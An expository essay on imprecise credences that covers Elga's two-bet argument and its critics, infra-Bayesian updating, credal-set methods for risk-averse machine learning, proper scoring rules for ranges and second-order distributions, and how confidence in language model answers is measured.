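Elga rejects the last two with the same example. Sally cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. In one situation she has just refused bet A, and in another she never heard of it. In both, she has won and lost nothing so far, has the same opinion about rain, and would get the same payoffs from bet B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept bet B in one situation and let her refuse it in the other. To the objection that she would be breaking a plan, he replies that she doesn't mind breaking plans, so "Don't break plans!" is no more plausible as a basic rule than "Don't break mirrors!"

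This is a good objection if only the consequences still open to Sally matter. Some theorists reject that assumption. They argue that people who keep their plans do better by their own standards, which gives Sally a reason to keep hers.

In a July 2026 online discussion of Elga's paper, one reader argued that none of these rules is needed, because anyone who knows that bet B is coming can choose among all four packages and rule out "neither" from the start. But if Sally settles on "only bet B", she first refuses bet A, and her range then still permits her to refuse bet B too, leaving her with neither. The reader conceded that the proposal was close to judging sequences.

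### Looking ahead with the worst-case rule

Chandler denies that every rule for credal sets lets an agent refuse both bets. Elga had treated the bets as separate gambles, but what you gain from bet A depends on what you will do about bet B. A follower of the worst-case rule who looks ahead can work backwards from the second offer. With the range of 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected values are:

| | Accept bet B | Refuse bet B | So you will |
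|---|---|---|---|
| After accepting bet A | $5 | −$5 | accept |
| After refusing bet A | −$7.50 | $0 | refuse |

Accepting bet A therefore leads to a sure $5, and refusing it leads to $0, so you accept both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld, and later Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, made the same point to Elga, who conceded in his errata that his argument fails against the worst-case rule.

The reply works only if you know you will follow the rule, remember your first choice and keep the same opinion of H. Chandler adds these conditions to Elga's principle and proves that the worst-case rule satisfies the weaker version. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still violate it because they permit either response to bet B, so you can't work out in advance which one you will give.

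Elga answers that the worst-case rule has other odd results, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as it did for Mark in White's coin game. He originally claimed that every rule for credal sets that forbids refusing both bets has one of the faults he listed. That claim was too strong, but a defender who relies on the worst-case rule must also accept its results in other cases.

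Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, challenges the assumption that you can predict your own later bets. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You might buy it, but you could easily have declined with the same evidence and preferences. Your answer could vary in the same way if you looked briefly at a jar and guessed whether it held at least 150 sweets. Mahtani thinks that such instability over a range of prices is typical of imprecise credences. With a sharp credence, it occurs at only one price.

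If you have refused bet A, taking the second bet in effect means paying $10 for a ticket that returns $25 if H is true, or 40 cents per dollar of payout. Since 0.4 lies well inside the range from 0.1 to 0.8, Mahtani expects you to waver, so you can't fill in the last column of the table. She concludes that planning and judging sequences of bets are the more promising ways to avoid the problem, because they can allow unstable betting in general and still rule out refusing both bets here.

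Mahtani's objection is convincing for people but weaker for a computer program that applies the worst-case rule exactly, since the program can calculate its next choice. But she would also say that a rule that settles every choice loses what made imprecise credences attractive, just as the midpoint rule did. She doesn't think sharp credences easily solve the problem either. If rationality requires them, and they imply stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense, because nearly everyone wavers over such tickets.

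### Permitting a mistake without requiring it

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. On their view, as Bradley (2019) explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, a decision rule should never force an agent into a sure loss, but it may allow some series of choices that lead to one. E-admissibility passes this weaker test because it lets the agent either refuse both bets or accept both.

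They also think that Elga's argument would prove too much, because the same reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Someone who can't rank two careers can also make a series of permissible choices that leads to a plainly worse result than another she could have had. Anyone who believes in incomparable goods therefore has a reason to resist the argument. Still, the loss in Elga's case is foreseeable, and a rule that permits it gives poor guidance.

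Bradley also considers three newer rules that do forbid refusing both bets. Under Moss's theory, an agent acts on one probability function from her set at a time and rarely switches. Rinard counts an action as definitely permissible only if every function in the set permits it, and no function permits refusing both bets. Rohan Sud's rule requires the agent to avoid a first step that could begin a bad sequence, so she must accept bet A.

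Bradley tests these rules with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. In this version, the bettor's two choices concern separate draws, and the first ball is put back before the second draw. She makes both choices before seeing either ball. All three rules avoid Elga's problem by requiring the whole series of choices to fit some function. No function fits a strict preference for the usual choices, so none of the rules can justify that preference.

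| Rule | Forbids refusing both of Elga's bets | Allows strict preference for the usual urn choices |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a sharp credence | yes | no |
| The three permissive rules, one bet at a time | no | yes |
| Moss, Rinard and Sud | yes | no |
| Worst-case rule, looking ahead | yes | yes |

A bettor who makes the usual choices only by breaking ties would switch to black if the prize for black rose by a cent, but Bradley thinks someone who really dislikes ambiguity would not. Only the worst-case rule passes both tests, but Bradley is unhappy with it because it ranks every pair of options, so it doesn't allow for options an agent can't compare.

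### How an agent can break its own plan

The worst-case rule also conflicts with the usual way of updating a credal set, as White's coin game shows. Each function in Mark's set gives p a probability x, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. That function then gives heads a probability of x after "p" and 1 − x after "not p".

Suppose Mark has $40 and knows before the toss that Jack will offer him the same $40 ticket, which pays $100 on heads, once he has seen the coin. He can compare four plans by how much money he expects to end up with:

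| Plan | Expected money | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever he sees | $50 | $50 |
| Decline whatever he sees | $40 | $40 |
| Buy only after "p" | 20 + 50x | $20 |
| Buy only after "not p" | 70 − 50x | $20 |

Under the worst-case rule, Mark should plan to buy, regardless of which face he sees. But seeing either face dilates his range of probabilities for heads, and under the same rule he should then keep his $40. He therefore always abandons his plan and ends up with $40 instead of an expected $50.

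With a sharp credence this can't happen. The expected value of a plan is then the average of its expected values after each observation, weighted by the probability of each observation, so the best plan consists of the best choice after each observation. Mark has no such guarantee because a different probability function gives his worst case after each observation.

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism that changes the update to prevent this. After an observation, the agent does the following for each function in its set:

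1. Keep the probabilities of the outcomes that fit the observation, without scaling them up to add to 1.
2. Add a constant equal to what the plan would have contributed, on average, in the cases that did not happen.

The agent then chooses the option whose lowest total is highest. (The full theory also rescales the whole set by a common factor, which doesn't affect the choice.)

After "p", Mark keeps a weight of x/2 on heads and (1 − x)/2 on tails. Had he seen "not p", his plan to buy would have contributed 50(1− x), so this becomes the constant. The totals are:

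Buy: 100 × x/2 + 50(1 − x) = 50

Decline: 40 × 1/2 + 50(1 − x) = 70 − 50x, which can be as low as 20

He buys the ticket, as planned. The function with x = 0 makes the ticket worthless after "p" but certain to win after "not p", and the constant reflects this.

To stay consistent, Mark has to let his new state of belief depend on what he wants and on what he would have done in a situation that never arose. Elga would object as he did with Sally. Suppose a stranger knows nothing about the game and has the same full range for heads. The ticket would pay her the same amounts, yet under the worst-case rule she should decline it, while Mark buys it. A defender can say that Mark's purchase is half of a hedge, but whether the other half should still matter after he has seen "p" is the same question that divides Elga from the theorists who favour keeping plans.

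Kosoy and Appel have another reason for using sets. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which is unrealistic when the agent is part of a world far more complicated than itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every even-numbered signal is a 1 and leave the odd-numbered ones open. Its set then contains every probability function that fits this pattern, however complicated the odd-numbered signals are. An agent that learns the pattern can rely on it and prepare for the worst about everything else. The aim is to guarantee that the agent will eventually do about as well as a true partial description allows. The guarantee may be weak, since an agent that prepares for the worst achieves much less than it could when the part left open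 is mostly harmless.

### Do we have to act on a best guess?

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that an agent should not always form a best guess and act on it. When considerations conflict and the evidence doesn't show how to weigh them, he thinks any exact estimate is arbitrary, even for an ideal reasoner. He instead recommends maximality, a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative has higher expected value under every probability in the set. Forecasters who give exact probabilities do beat chance on some political questions, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would be as successful about the distant future. When maximality leaves several options open, he thinks an agent can choose among them on other grounds, such as moral considerations that don't depend on the disputed consequences.

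The usual reply is that acting forces us to weigh the possibilities anyway. Someone who takes the ticket on rain over the ticket on dry weather acts as if rain had a probability of at least 0.5, so she might as well choose that probability carefully. The person who opened the online discussion of Elga's paper similarly used its conclusion to dismiss an argument, based on imprecise credences, that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

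But a choice between two tickets shows at most that one probability is not below another, and the bettor may have tossed a coin. Some choices fit no weighting. The certain $45 in the first table, for example, is not the best option at any probability of rain. Even when a choice fits some weighting, it does not show that the bettor had a reason to prefer that weighting to the others. The reply is better as practical advice. Hearing that both options are permissible does not help a person who must choose between two careers or two charities, and a rough best guess may be a better way to decide than whatever they would use instead.

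However, maximality does sometimes rule out an option. The reader who wanted to consider Elga's bets together described a donor who worries that economic growth harms the climate and that climate policy slows growth. If each project's side effect is smaller than the other project's direct benefit, giving to both is better than giving to neither under every function, although either gift alone might do harm. The two gifts work like bets A and B. Another participant pointed out that sharp credences can also support dividing the money, since each extra dollar usually does less good than the one before.

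### Cautious decisions in machine learning

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case rule to systems that need to avoid disasters. It measures risk by the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. A system can try to minimise this average with a single estimated probability function, but the estimate is least reliable for rare events, which matter most here.

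The method builds a credal set, which is a set of probability functions, for each new case from similar cases in the training data. It keeps every function that fits those cases nearly as well as the best-fitting one, so the set is wide when there are few similar cases. For each option, the system then uses the functions in the set to calculate the expected amount by which the loss will exceed a threshold. It chooses the option for which the highest of these expected amounts is lowest.

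The system's forecast may therefore differ from its best estimate. In one example, the known probability is 0.8, the loss threshold is 0.5, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. The best forecast is then about 0.61. Lowering the forecast from 0.8 to 0.61 does no harm if the likely answer is right, because the loss stays within the threshold, and it reduces the loss if that answer is wrong.

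Löhr and colleagues trained a network on medical images and tested it on versions with five levels of corruption. At every level, their method matched or beat the other methods they tested on average loss in the worst 1, 5 and 20 percent of cases. Its average loss over all cases was slightly higher than the others' when the corruption was mild and lower when it was severe.

In another experiment, agents plan routes in a simulated driving task. A short route to the target crosses three hazardous squares, and about 27 percent of drives along it end in a crash. The reward is set so that this route is still better on average than a long, safe detour. The agents can't explore and have to plan from a fixed record with only a few visits to each hazardous square.

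| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, maximises average reward | always takes the short route |
| Best estimate, avoids large losses | takes the short route while the record is too small to show a crash |
| Credal set, avoids large losses | always takes the detour and never crashes |

If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10 percent of the time, and five visits to one of them will produce no crash 59 percent of the time. The best estimate of that square's crash probability is then zero, so even an agent that avoids large losses has no reason to avoid it. A credal set can also include higher probabilities. If it includes every crash probability that makes the record at least a tenth as likely as the best estimate does, it ranges from zero to 0.37 after five safe visits and from zero to about 0.045 after fifty. The designer has to choose the cutoff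 of one tenth, much as Walley's bettor had to choose how fast to learn.

The driving result shows that using a set of probabilities is safer than estimating the chance of a crash as zero, which is a weak baseline. An agent with a flat second-order distribution would put that chance at 1/7 after five safe visits, and if it also avoided large losses, it might have taken the detour too. Löhr and colleagues did not include such an agent in the driving task, so the test doesn't show whether safety required a set of probabilities or only some allowance for how little the agent had seen.

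## Rewarding honest reports of uncertainty

Löhr and colleagues built a system that forecasts 0.61 in a case where it knows the probability is 0.8, because the lower figure reduces the loss it is built to minimise. Anyone who relies on another agent's probabilities faces the same risk that the agent will report something other than what it believes. A human forecaster has a reason to report whatever earns the best score, and training pushes a neural network towards whatever its loss function penalises least. Statisticians know how to set the penalties for single probabilities so that an honest report has the lowest expected penalty, but several theorems show that this approach fails for second-order distributions and credal sets.

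### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of q, her penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is p, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero if she reports q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best only by reporting honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. A rule is merely proper if honesty is never worse than another report but may tie with one.

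Many natural penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the truth, which is 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would then expect these penalties:

| Report | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance, she should claim to be certain of rain.

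De Finetti considered both forecasts and betting prices as ways to find out someone's credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, explain why he came to see an advantage in forecasts. Suppose a bookmaker has to name one price at which she will either buy or sell a $1 ticket on an event, and she suspects that the customer already knows the result. A customer who knows the result will always take the winning side. Her only hope of not losing is to name $1 if she thinks the event more likely than not, and $0 otherwise, so her price shows only whether her credence is above one half. Letting her name separate buying and selling prices, as Walley did, makes this worse. She can then avoid any loss by offering to buy at $0 and sell at $1, which makes her look completely ignorant whatever she believes.

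A forecaster who faces a scoring rule has no opponent, so this problem disappears. But the forecaster must still care about the penalty in proportion to its size, and a penalty of a given size must matter equally whether or not the event happens. Schervish and colleagues mention a forecaster whose preferred forecast depends on the currency of the penalty, because the exchange rate will depend on what happens.

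### Two beliefs with the same mean

Suppose we want a forecaster to report a whole second-order distribution but will see only one outcome. The bettor with the two coins is a good test case because her distributions for the untested coin, Beta(1, 1), and the tested one, Beta(50, 50), have the same mean.

Let L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) be the penalties for reporting a distribution R. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) define the expected penalty in the natural way. Average over the chances θ that the forecaster considers possible, and for each chance average over the outcomes:

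E[θ × L(R, heads) + (1 − θ) × L(R, tails)].

The penalties don't depend on θ, so this equals

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails),

where m is the mean of her distribution. Nothing else about the distribution appears in the formula. For both coins m is 0.5, so any report R has the same expected penalty for one coin as for the other. If reporting Beta(1, 1) is best for the untested coin, it is also best for the tested coin. No rule can make honesty the only best policy for both.

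The argument works for any number of outcomes and any penalty. It uses the same algebra as Kyburg's argument about bets, since a penalty that depends on one outcome is a kind of bet. It still allows rules that are proper but not strictly proper. For example, if the Brier score is applied to the mean of the reported distribution, an honest report minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty, but so does any other distribution with the same mean.

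Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, part of which seems to be wrong as stated. According to that part, a loss can't even be proper if it is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the report's mean gives the actual outcome a higher probability. But with two outcomes, the Brier score of the mean meets both conditions and is proper. The argument from the mean doesn't depend on this theorem and is enough to rule out strictly proper rules.

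### Evidential deep learning

The result matters most for evidential deep learning, a family of methods that train a neural network to output a second-order distribution directly. The network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution for a question with two possible answers, and a Dirichlet distribution for a question with more. The training data contain one observed answer per case.

A typical loss function has two parts. The first is an ordinary loss, such as the Brier score, averaged over the chances in the reported distribution. The second is a constant λ multiplied by a measure of how far the report is from the flat distribution. It is meant to stop the network from always reporting a sharp peak.

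Coin tosses show why the first part would lead to a peak. Write y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, and let m and V be the mean and variance of the reported distribution. With the Brier score, the first part of the loss is

(m − y)² + V.

The variance only counts against a report, however much information the network has. If λ is zero, the best report puts all its weight on a single chance, which amounts to a claim of perfect knowledge.

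With a positive λ, the best report balances the two parts, and for small λ its variance is about λ/2. If λ is 0.01 and half of the tosses land heads, the best report is roughly Beta(25, 25), whether the data contain a hundred tosses or a million. Whoever chooses λ therefore also chooses how much uncertainty the network reports. Bengs and colleagues had shown in 2022 that the existing losses for classification do not encourage faithful reports, and they credit Meinert and colleagues with similar findings for regression, where the network predicts a quantity.

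The best-known method for regression, from Amini and colleagues in 2020, penalises confidence differently, by multiplying the size of the network's error by a number that grows with its confidence. Suppose a network has learned exactly which bell curve a quantity follows, and its output expresses complete confidence in that curve. Individual values still vary around the middle of the curve, so there is almost always some error, and the penalty is infinite. The penalty would be lower if the output expressed less confidence, even though the network has nothing left to learn.

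These methods may still help detect unfamiliar inputs. A trained network never minimises its loss perfectly, and a poor fit can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar, as with the random-set networks. But the loss function does not justify treating the width of the reported distribution as the network's actual second-order uncertainty.

Bengs and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from using a single outcome to judge a claim about probabilities. Testing such a claim directly would require observed probabilities, which nobody has. They conclude that learning about second-order uncertainty has to be Bayesian. Bayesian learning needs a starting distribution, which affects how much uncertainty the learner reports.

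### A walk around a loop of ranges

There is a related obstacle to scoring credal sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability. According to Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, the three statisticians showed in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule with real-valued scores is strictly proper for such forecasts.

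A short argument shows why. Suppose a rule assigns every range one penalty if it rains and another if it stays dry, and that similar ranges get similar penalties. Consider the penalties for a dry day along this route:

1. Start at the range 0.2 to 0.6.
2. Raise the lower end gradually to 0.4.
3. Raise the upper end to 0.8.
4. Bring the lower end back down to 0.2.
5. Bring the upper end back down to 0.6.

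The penalty for a dry day changes smoothly along the route and finishes where it began. Two different ranges on the route must therefore have the same dry-day penalty, just as a walker on a hilly loop passes the same height once going up and once coming down. On a rainy day, one of these two ranges has a penalty at least as low as the other's, so it is at least as good whatever the weather. A forecaster who holds the other range has no reason to report it.

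The argument does not apply to single probabilities because they lie on a line. Someone who moves from 0.2 to 0.8 and back passes through the same forecasts twice, so two different forecasts need not have the same penalty.

Using discontinuous scores does little to solve the problem. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) shows that the penalties would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties for some reports does not help either, and the same result applies to belief functions.

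### Accuracy and the case for imprecise credences

Philosophers also use scoring rules to measure how close a belief is to the truth, even when nobody reports the belief or is paid for its accuracy. Joyce uses this measure to defend the axioms for sharp probabilities, arguing roughly that if someone's credences break the axioms, some other credences would have been more accurate whatever happened. But Joyce also holds that poor evidence requires a credal set, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the impossibility result to argue that these two views conflict.

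The conflict depends on a principle called strict immodesty, which says that a rational person, thinking only about accuracy, must regard her own belief as the only rational one. A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees this for sharp credences, but the walk around the loop shows that no continuous measure of accuracy can guarantee it for ranges.

Joyce responds by denying that one number can measure the inaccuracy of a credal set. If a person's range is 1/3 to 2/3, the inaccuracy of her belief might be a set of numbers, one for each probability in the range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that the same reasoning would cause trouble for sharp credences. Suppose Jim is confident that it often rains in Seattle, and equally confident that Munich is in northern Germany. Combining the accuracy of these two beliefs into one overall figure requires a judgement about how much each topic matters,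 and people who base rationality on accuracy alone want to avoid such judgements.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to weaken strict immodesty, so that a rational person must regard her own belief as one of the rational ones. Some measures of accuracy satisfy this weaker principle but, given some mild further conditions, every such measure must give a range the same score as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, a belief of 0 to 1 is always exactly as accurate as a belief of 0.5. Schoenfield's view that accuracy alone never requires imprecise credences rests on a related result, proved from different assumptions.

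Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree with Schoenfield about accuracy but, unlike some philosophers, don't take this as a reason to give up imprecise credences. They think the case for them was always about the quality of a person's evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that US President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Bill is as accurate as the historian on this point, but her evidence is much better.

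This is a good defence of holding imprecise credences, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reward people for reporting them. If a range always scores the same as some number inside it, a forecaster can report that number instead and lose nothing.

Konek replies to the impossibility result by representing a belief as the bets a person finds acceptable, and scoring those bets. A person makes a type 1 error by accepting a bet that loses, and a type 2 error by failing to accept a bet that would not have lost. Suppose Julie can pay $40 for a ticket on match B that pays $100 if Anna wins. If her credence that Anna will win is exactly 0.5, she buys the ticket, and she makes a type 1 error if Anna loses. If her range is 0 to 1, she declines, and she makes a type 2 error if Anna wins. Konek's rules average the two kinds of error, so a wide range can be reasonable for someone who would rather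 miss good bets than accept bad ones.

Konek aims to show that for every coherent set of acceptable bets, some rule of this kind makes that set a permissible choice, and that the rule's other permissible choices are also coherent. The 2023 paper makes progress towards this but does not fully show it. The aim is compatible with the impossibility theorem, under which no single rule can make honesty the only best policy for every range. The approach is better at explaining why a person might sensibly have a wide range than at finding out what her range is, because the user would have to pick a suitable rule before knowing it.

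### Drawing the average at random

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives another version of the impossibility result, without assuming that the score is continuous. A rule is proper here if an honest report has an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every function in the forecaster's set. To be strictly proper, the rule must also give the honest report a strictly better expected score in at least one of these comparisons.

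Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of exactly 0.5 and another gives it a range from 0 to 1. A strictly proper scoring rule has to make reporting 0.5 strictly better for the first forecaster than reporting 0 to 1. But the second forecaster's set of probability functions includes one that also gives rain 0.5, and under that function the rule has to make reporting 0 to 1 at least as good as reporting 0.5. These requirements contradict each other, so no such rule exists.

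Singh and colleagues think the trouble comes from leaving out the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a credal set often can't rank two reports, because which one is better depends on which probability function in the set she uses. In their scheme, the user announces a method for combining the probabilities in a set, uses it to choose an action, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting profit. The forecaster uses the same method to rank her possible reports.

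One announced method is not enough, because different sets can lead to the same action. If the user always acts on the midpoint, a forecaster with the range 0.4 to 0.6 could equally well report 0.5, or 0 to 1. The user therefore announces only that the method will be drawn at random. For a single event it can work like this:

1. The forecaster reports a range from q₁ to q₂.
2. The user draws a weight w between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
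3. The user acts on the number w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₂.
4. The forecaster pays the Brier penalty for that number.

If the forecaster's true range runs from p₁ to p₂, she judges each draw by the matching point in her own set, w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the errors in her two reported ends. By her reckoning, the average cost of dishonesty is then

(d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²) / 3,

which is zero only if both errors are zero. For a true range of 0.4 to 0.6, the extra penalties she expects are:

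| Report | User acts on the midpoint | User follows the worst-case rule | User draws the weight at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Only the random draw makes honesty the single best policy. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with this range.

For each draw, the forecaster considers only one weighted average of the functions in her set. She no longer has to find honesty best under every function, so this does not conflict with the impossibility theorem. In effect, the user asks for a sharp forecast from a randomly chosen point in her range, and she must have both ends right to be ready for every question.

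However, it is doubtful that a forecaster should reason this way. Averaged over the draw, the penalty for an honest report of 0.4 to 0.6 is (0.5 − y)² + 0.0033, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for a report of exactly 0.5 is (0.5 − y)², which is lower than that average whether or not it rains. The honest report looks better only because the forecaster treats the chance of rain as 0.4 when the draw picks the lower end and as 0.6 when it picks the upper end, although the draw has nothing to do with the weather.

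The scheme therefore works for a forecaster who adopts the user's way of settling conflicts, but not for one who only wants a low penalty. A network trained directly on these penalties would learn to report a single number. The scheme also recovers only the ends of a range, so it loses any gap in the middle, like the one in Julie's set for match C.

### Listing every acceptable forecast

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary scoring rule but change what they ask the forecaster. She considers sharp forecasts of a single event, each of which would be scored by a strictly proper rule, and says which ones she finds admissible. Her answer depends on how she makes decisions with a credal set.

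Under E-admissibility, a forecast is admissible if it is best according to at least one function in her set. Because the rule is strictly proper, 0.3 is the only best forecast according to a function that gives rain a probability of 0.3, and the same holds for every other function. The admissible forecasts are therefore exactly the probabilities of rain in her set, with the same gaps, if any.

Maximality excludes a forecast only if another does better under every probability function in the forecaster's set. Suppose the set contains 0.1 and 0.9 but nothing in between. Raising a forecast of 0.5 makes it worse under the function that gives 0.1, and lowering it makes it worse under the function that gives 0.9. No alternative does better under both, so maximality allows 0.5. In general, the forecasts that maximality allows form the closed convex hull of the set, which includes the endpoints and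 fills any gaps.

The worst-case rule returns only one number. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, and any other forecast risks a larger penalty if every probability from 0 to 1 is possible. A forecaster who follows the rule will report 0.5 if it lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in her set. Otherwise, she will report whichever of those two is closer to 0.5.

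| Set of probabilities | E-admissibility | Maximality | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 (match A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 (match B) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.1, or 0.9 to 1 (match C) | 0 to 0.1, or 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |

Someone who follows the worst-case rule therefore gives the same forecast for all three tennis matches. For match C, she reports a number that no function in her set assigns.

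Her forecast also depends on which strictly proper rule the user picks. Schervish and colleagues describe one with a penalty of 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if the event happens and 2q³ if it doesn't. The two penalties are equal at q = 1/√3, or about 0.577, so someone with the range 0.3 to 0.8 would now report 0.577. E-admissibility and maximality give the same answers for every strictly proper rule.

The wording of a question can change which forecast minimizes the worst-case penalty. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a football match, is scored with the Brier penalty, and chooses her forecasts this way. If a user asks separately about a home win, a draw and an away win, the forecaster gives each a probability of 1/3. If the user asks about "home win" and "home win or draw", the forecaster gives both a probability of 1/2, which implies that a draw is impossible.

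The success of E-admissibility is also consistent with the impossibility theorems. The theorems concern a penalty that depends on the reported set and the outcome, whereas here the scoring rule applies only to individual forecasts. A forecaster who leaves half of the admissible forecasts off her list is therefore not penalized. If the user asks her to submit a single forecast for scoring, she can pick any that she finds admissible, and the user learns only one member of her set. The method specifies exactly what a cooperative forecaster should report, but it gives an uncooperative one, or a network in training, no incentive to report it.

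### Two outcomes for the same case

The argument about second-order distributions assumed that the user sees only one outcome. If the user sees two tosses, the bettor can forecast both the chance of heads on one toss and the chance of heads on both. Under a strictly proper rule, she does best by reporting both credences honestly, and the user can then calculate the variance, which measures how spread out her opinion is.

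The same idea works for training. Suppose a learner sees many coins that look identical to it. One box holds only fair coins. In a second box, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. With one toss per coin, both boxes produce heads half the time, and no amount of data will distinguish them. With two tosses per coin, the two results differ half the time in the first box and never in the second.

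*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict two independent answers to the same question and lets it look at the first answer while predicting the second. A model that already knows the right probabilities learns nothing new from the first answer, so if its prediction changes after looking, it did not know them. The researchers prove that a model which uses the first answer whenever this helps is second-order calibrated, meaning that its estimates of its own error are right on average across the cases that it treats alike.

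*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any number of outcomes per case. Its predictor outputs a mixture of probability functions. The predictor has higher-order calibration if, among all the cases that receive the same mixture, the distribution of true probabilities matches that mixture. Its estimate of first-order uncertainty then equals the true average of that uncertainty over those cases, with no assumptions about how the data arose.

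More outcomes reveal more of the distribution's shape. Pairs of tosses determine only the mean and variance, so they can't distinguish a flat distribution from one with half its weight at 0.21 and half at 0.79. Three tosses can't either, because both distributions are symmetric. With four tosses, the probability of all heads is 0.200 for the flat distribution and 0.194 for the other, a difference that would take a lot of data to detect.

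Suitable data exist where several people label the same item. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small pictures. Other sources could be several doctors reading the same scan or several people answering the same survey question. The labels have to be independent. If the second doctor has seen the first one's diagnosis, the two will agree too often, and the learner will count the extra agreement as a gap in its own knowledge.

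For a question with a fixed answer, a second outcome is easy to get but adds nothing. Two correct records of the obscure chemist's birthday always match, no matter how much the learner knows about him.

Pairs also cover only the kinds of cases the learner has seen, so they would not help with the hidden bit in Young's example. For many one-off events, such as an election or a war, nobody can collect a second outcome under the same conditions.

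## Asking a language model for a number or a range

In the theory of scoring rules, the forecaster knows her own credence and the problem is to get an honest report of it. Language models raise an earlier problem, because it isn't clear which number, if any, is a model's credence. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist and the model answers "1847". Three numbers could be its credence in that answer:

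- **Token probability:** the probability the model gave to "1847" when choosing what to write next.
- **Sampling frequency:** how often the model answers 1847 if the user asks the same question many times.
- **Stated confidence:** the figure the model gives when the user asks how likely its answer is to be right.

If a model answers immediately with a single token, the first two should be nearly equal. In practice they differ, because a model may word the same answer in several ways or reason at length before giving it. Users can also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Lowering it from the standard value of 1 to 0.5 turns a 60–40 split between two tokens into about 69–31.

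Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, warn against simply equating sampling frequency with credence. The spread in a model's answers comes from the random choice of words, while credence is about the chemist. The two can differ. A person who gives 1847 a credence of 0.7 and 1848 a credence of 0.3, and who wants to be right, will answer 1847 every time. Researchers who use sampling usually assume, without saying so, that frequency and credence match.

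### Do the three numbers agree?

Matta and colleagues compared three measures on an open-weight reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, using 1,500 short factual questions. They asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to the word "true" in place of the token probability of the answer itself. They drew 16 answers to each question to measure the sampling frequency.

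The table gives each measure's AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right. The last column is the sum of the model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to one question.

| Measure | AUROC | Calibration error | Total over different answers |
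|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.78 | about 6 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.60 | 0.70 | about 5 |
| Sampling frequency | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1 |

If only one answer can be right, the probabilities of the answers can't add up to more than 1. The model rated each answer separately and gave almost all of them a confidence near 1, so no single probability function can produce these confidences.

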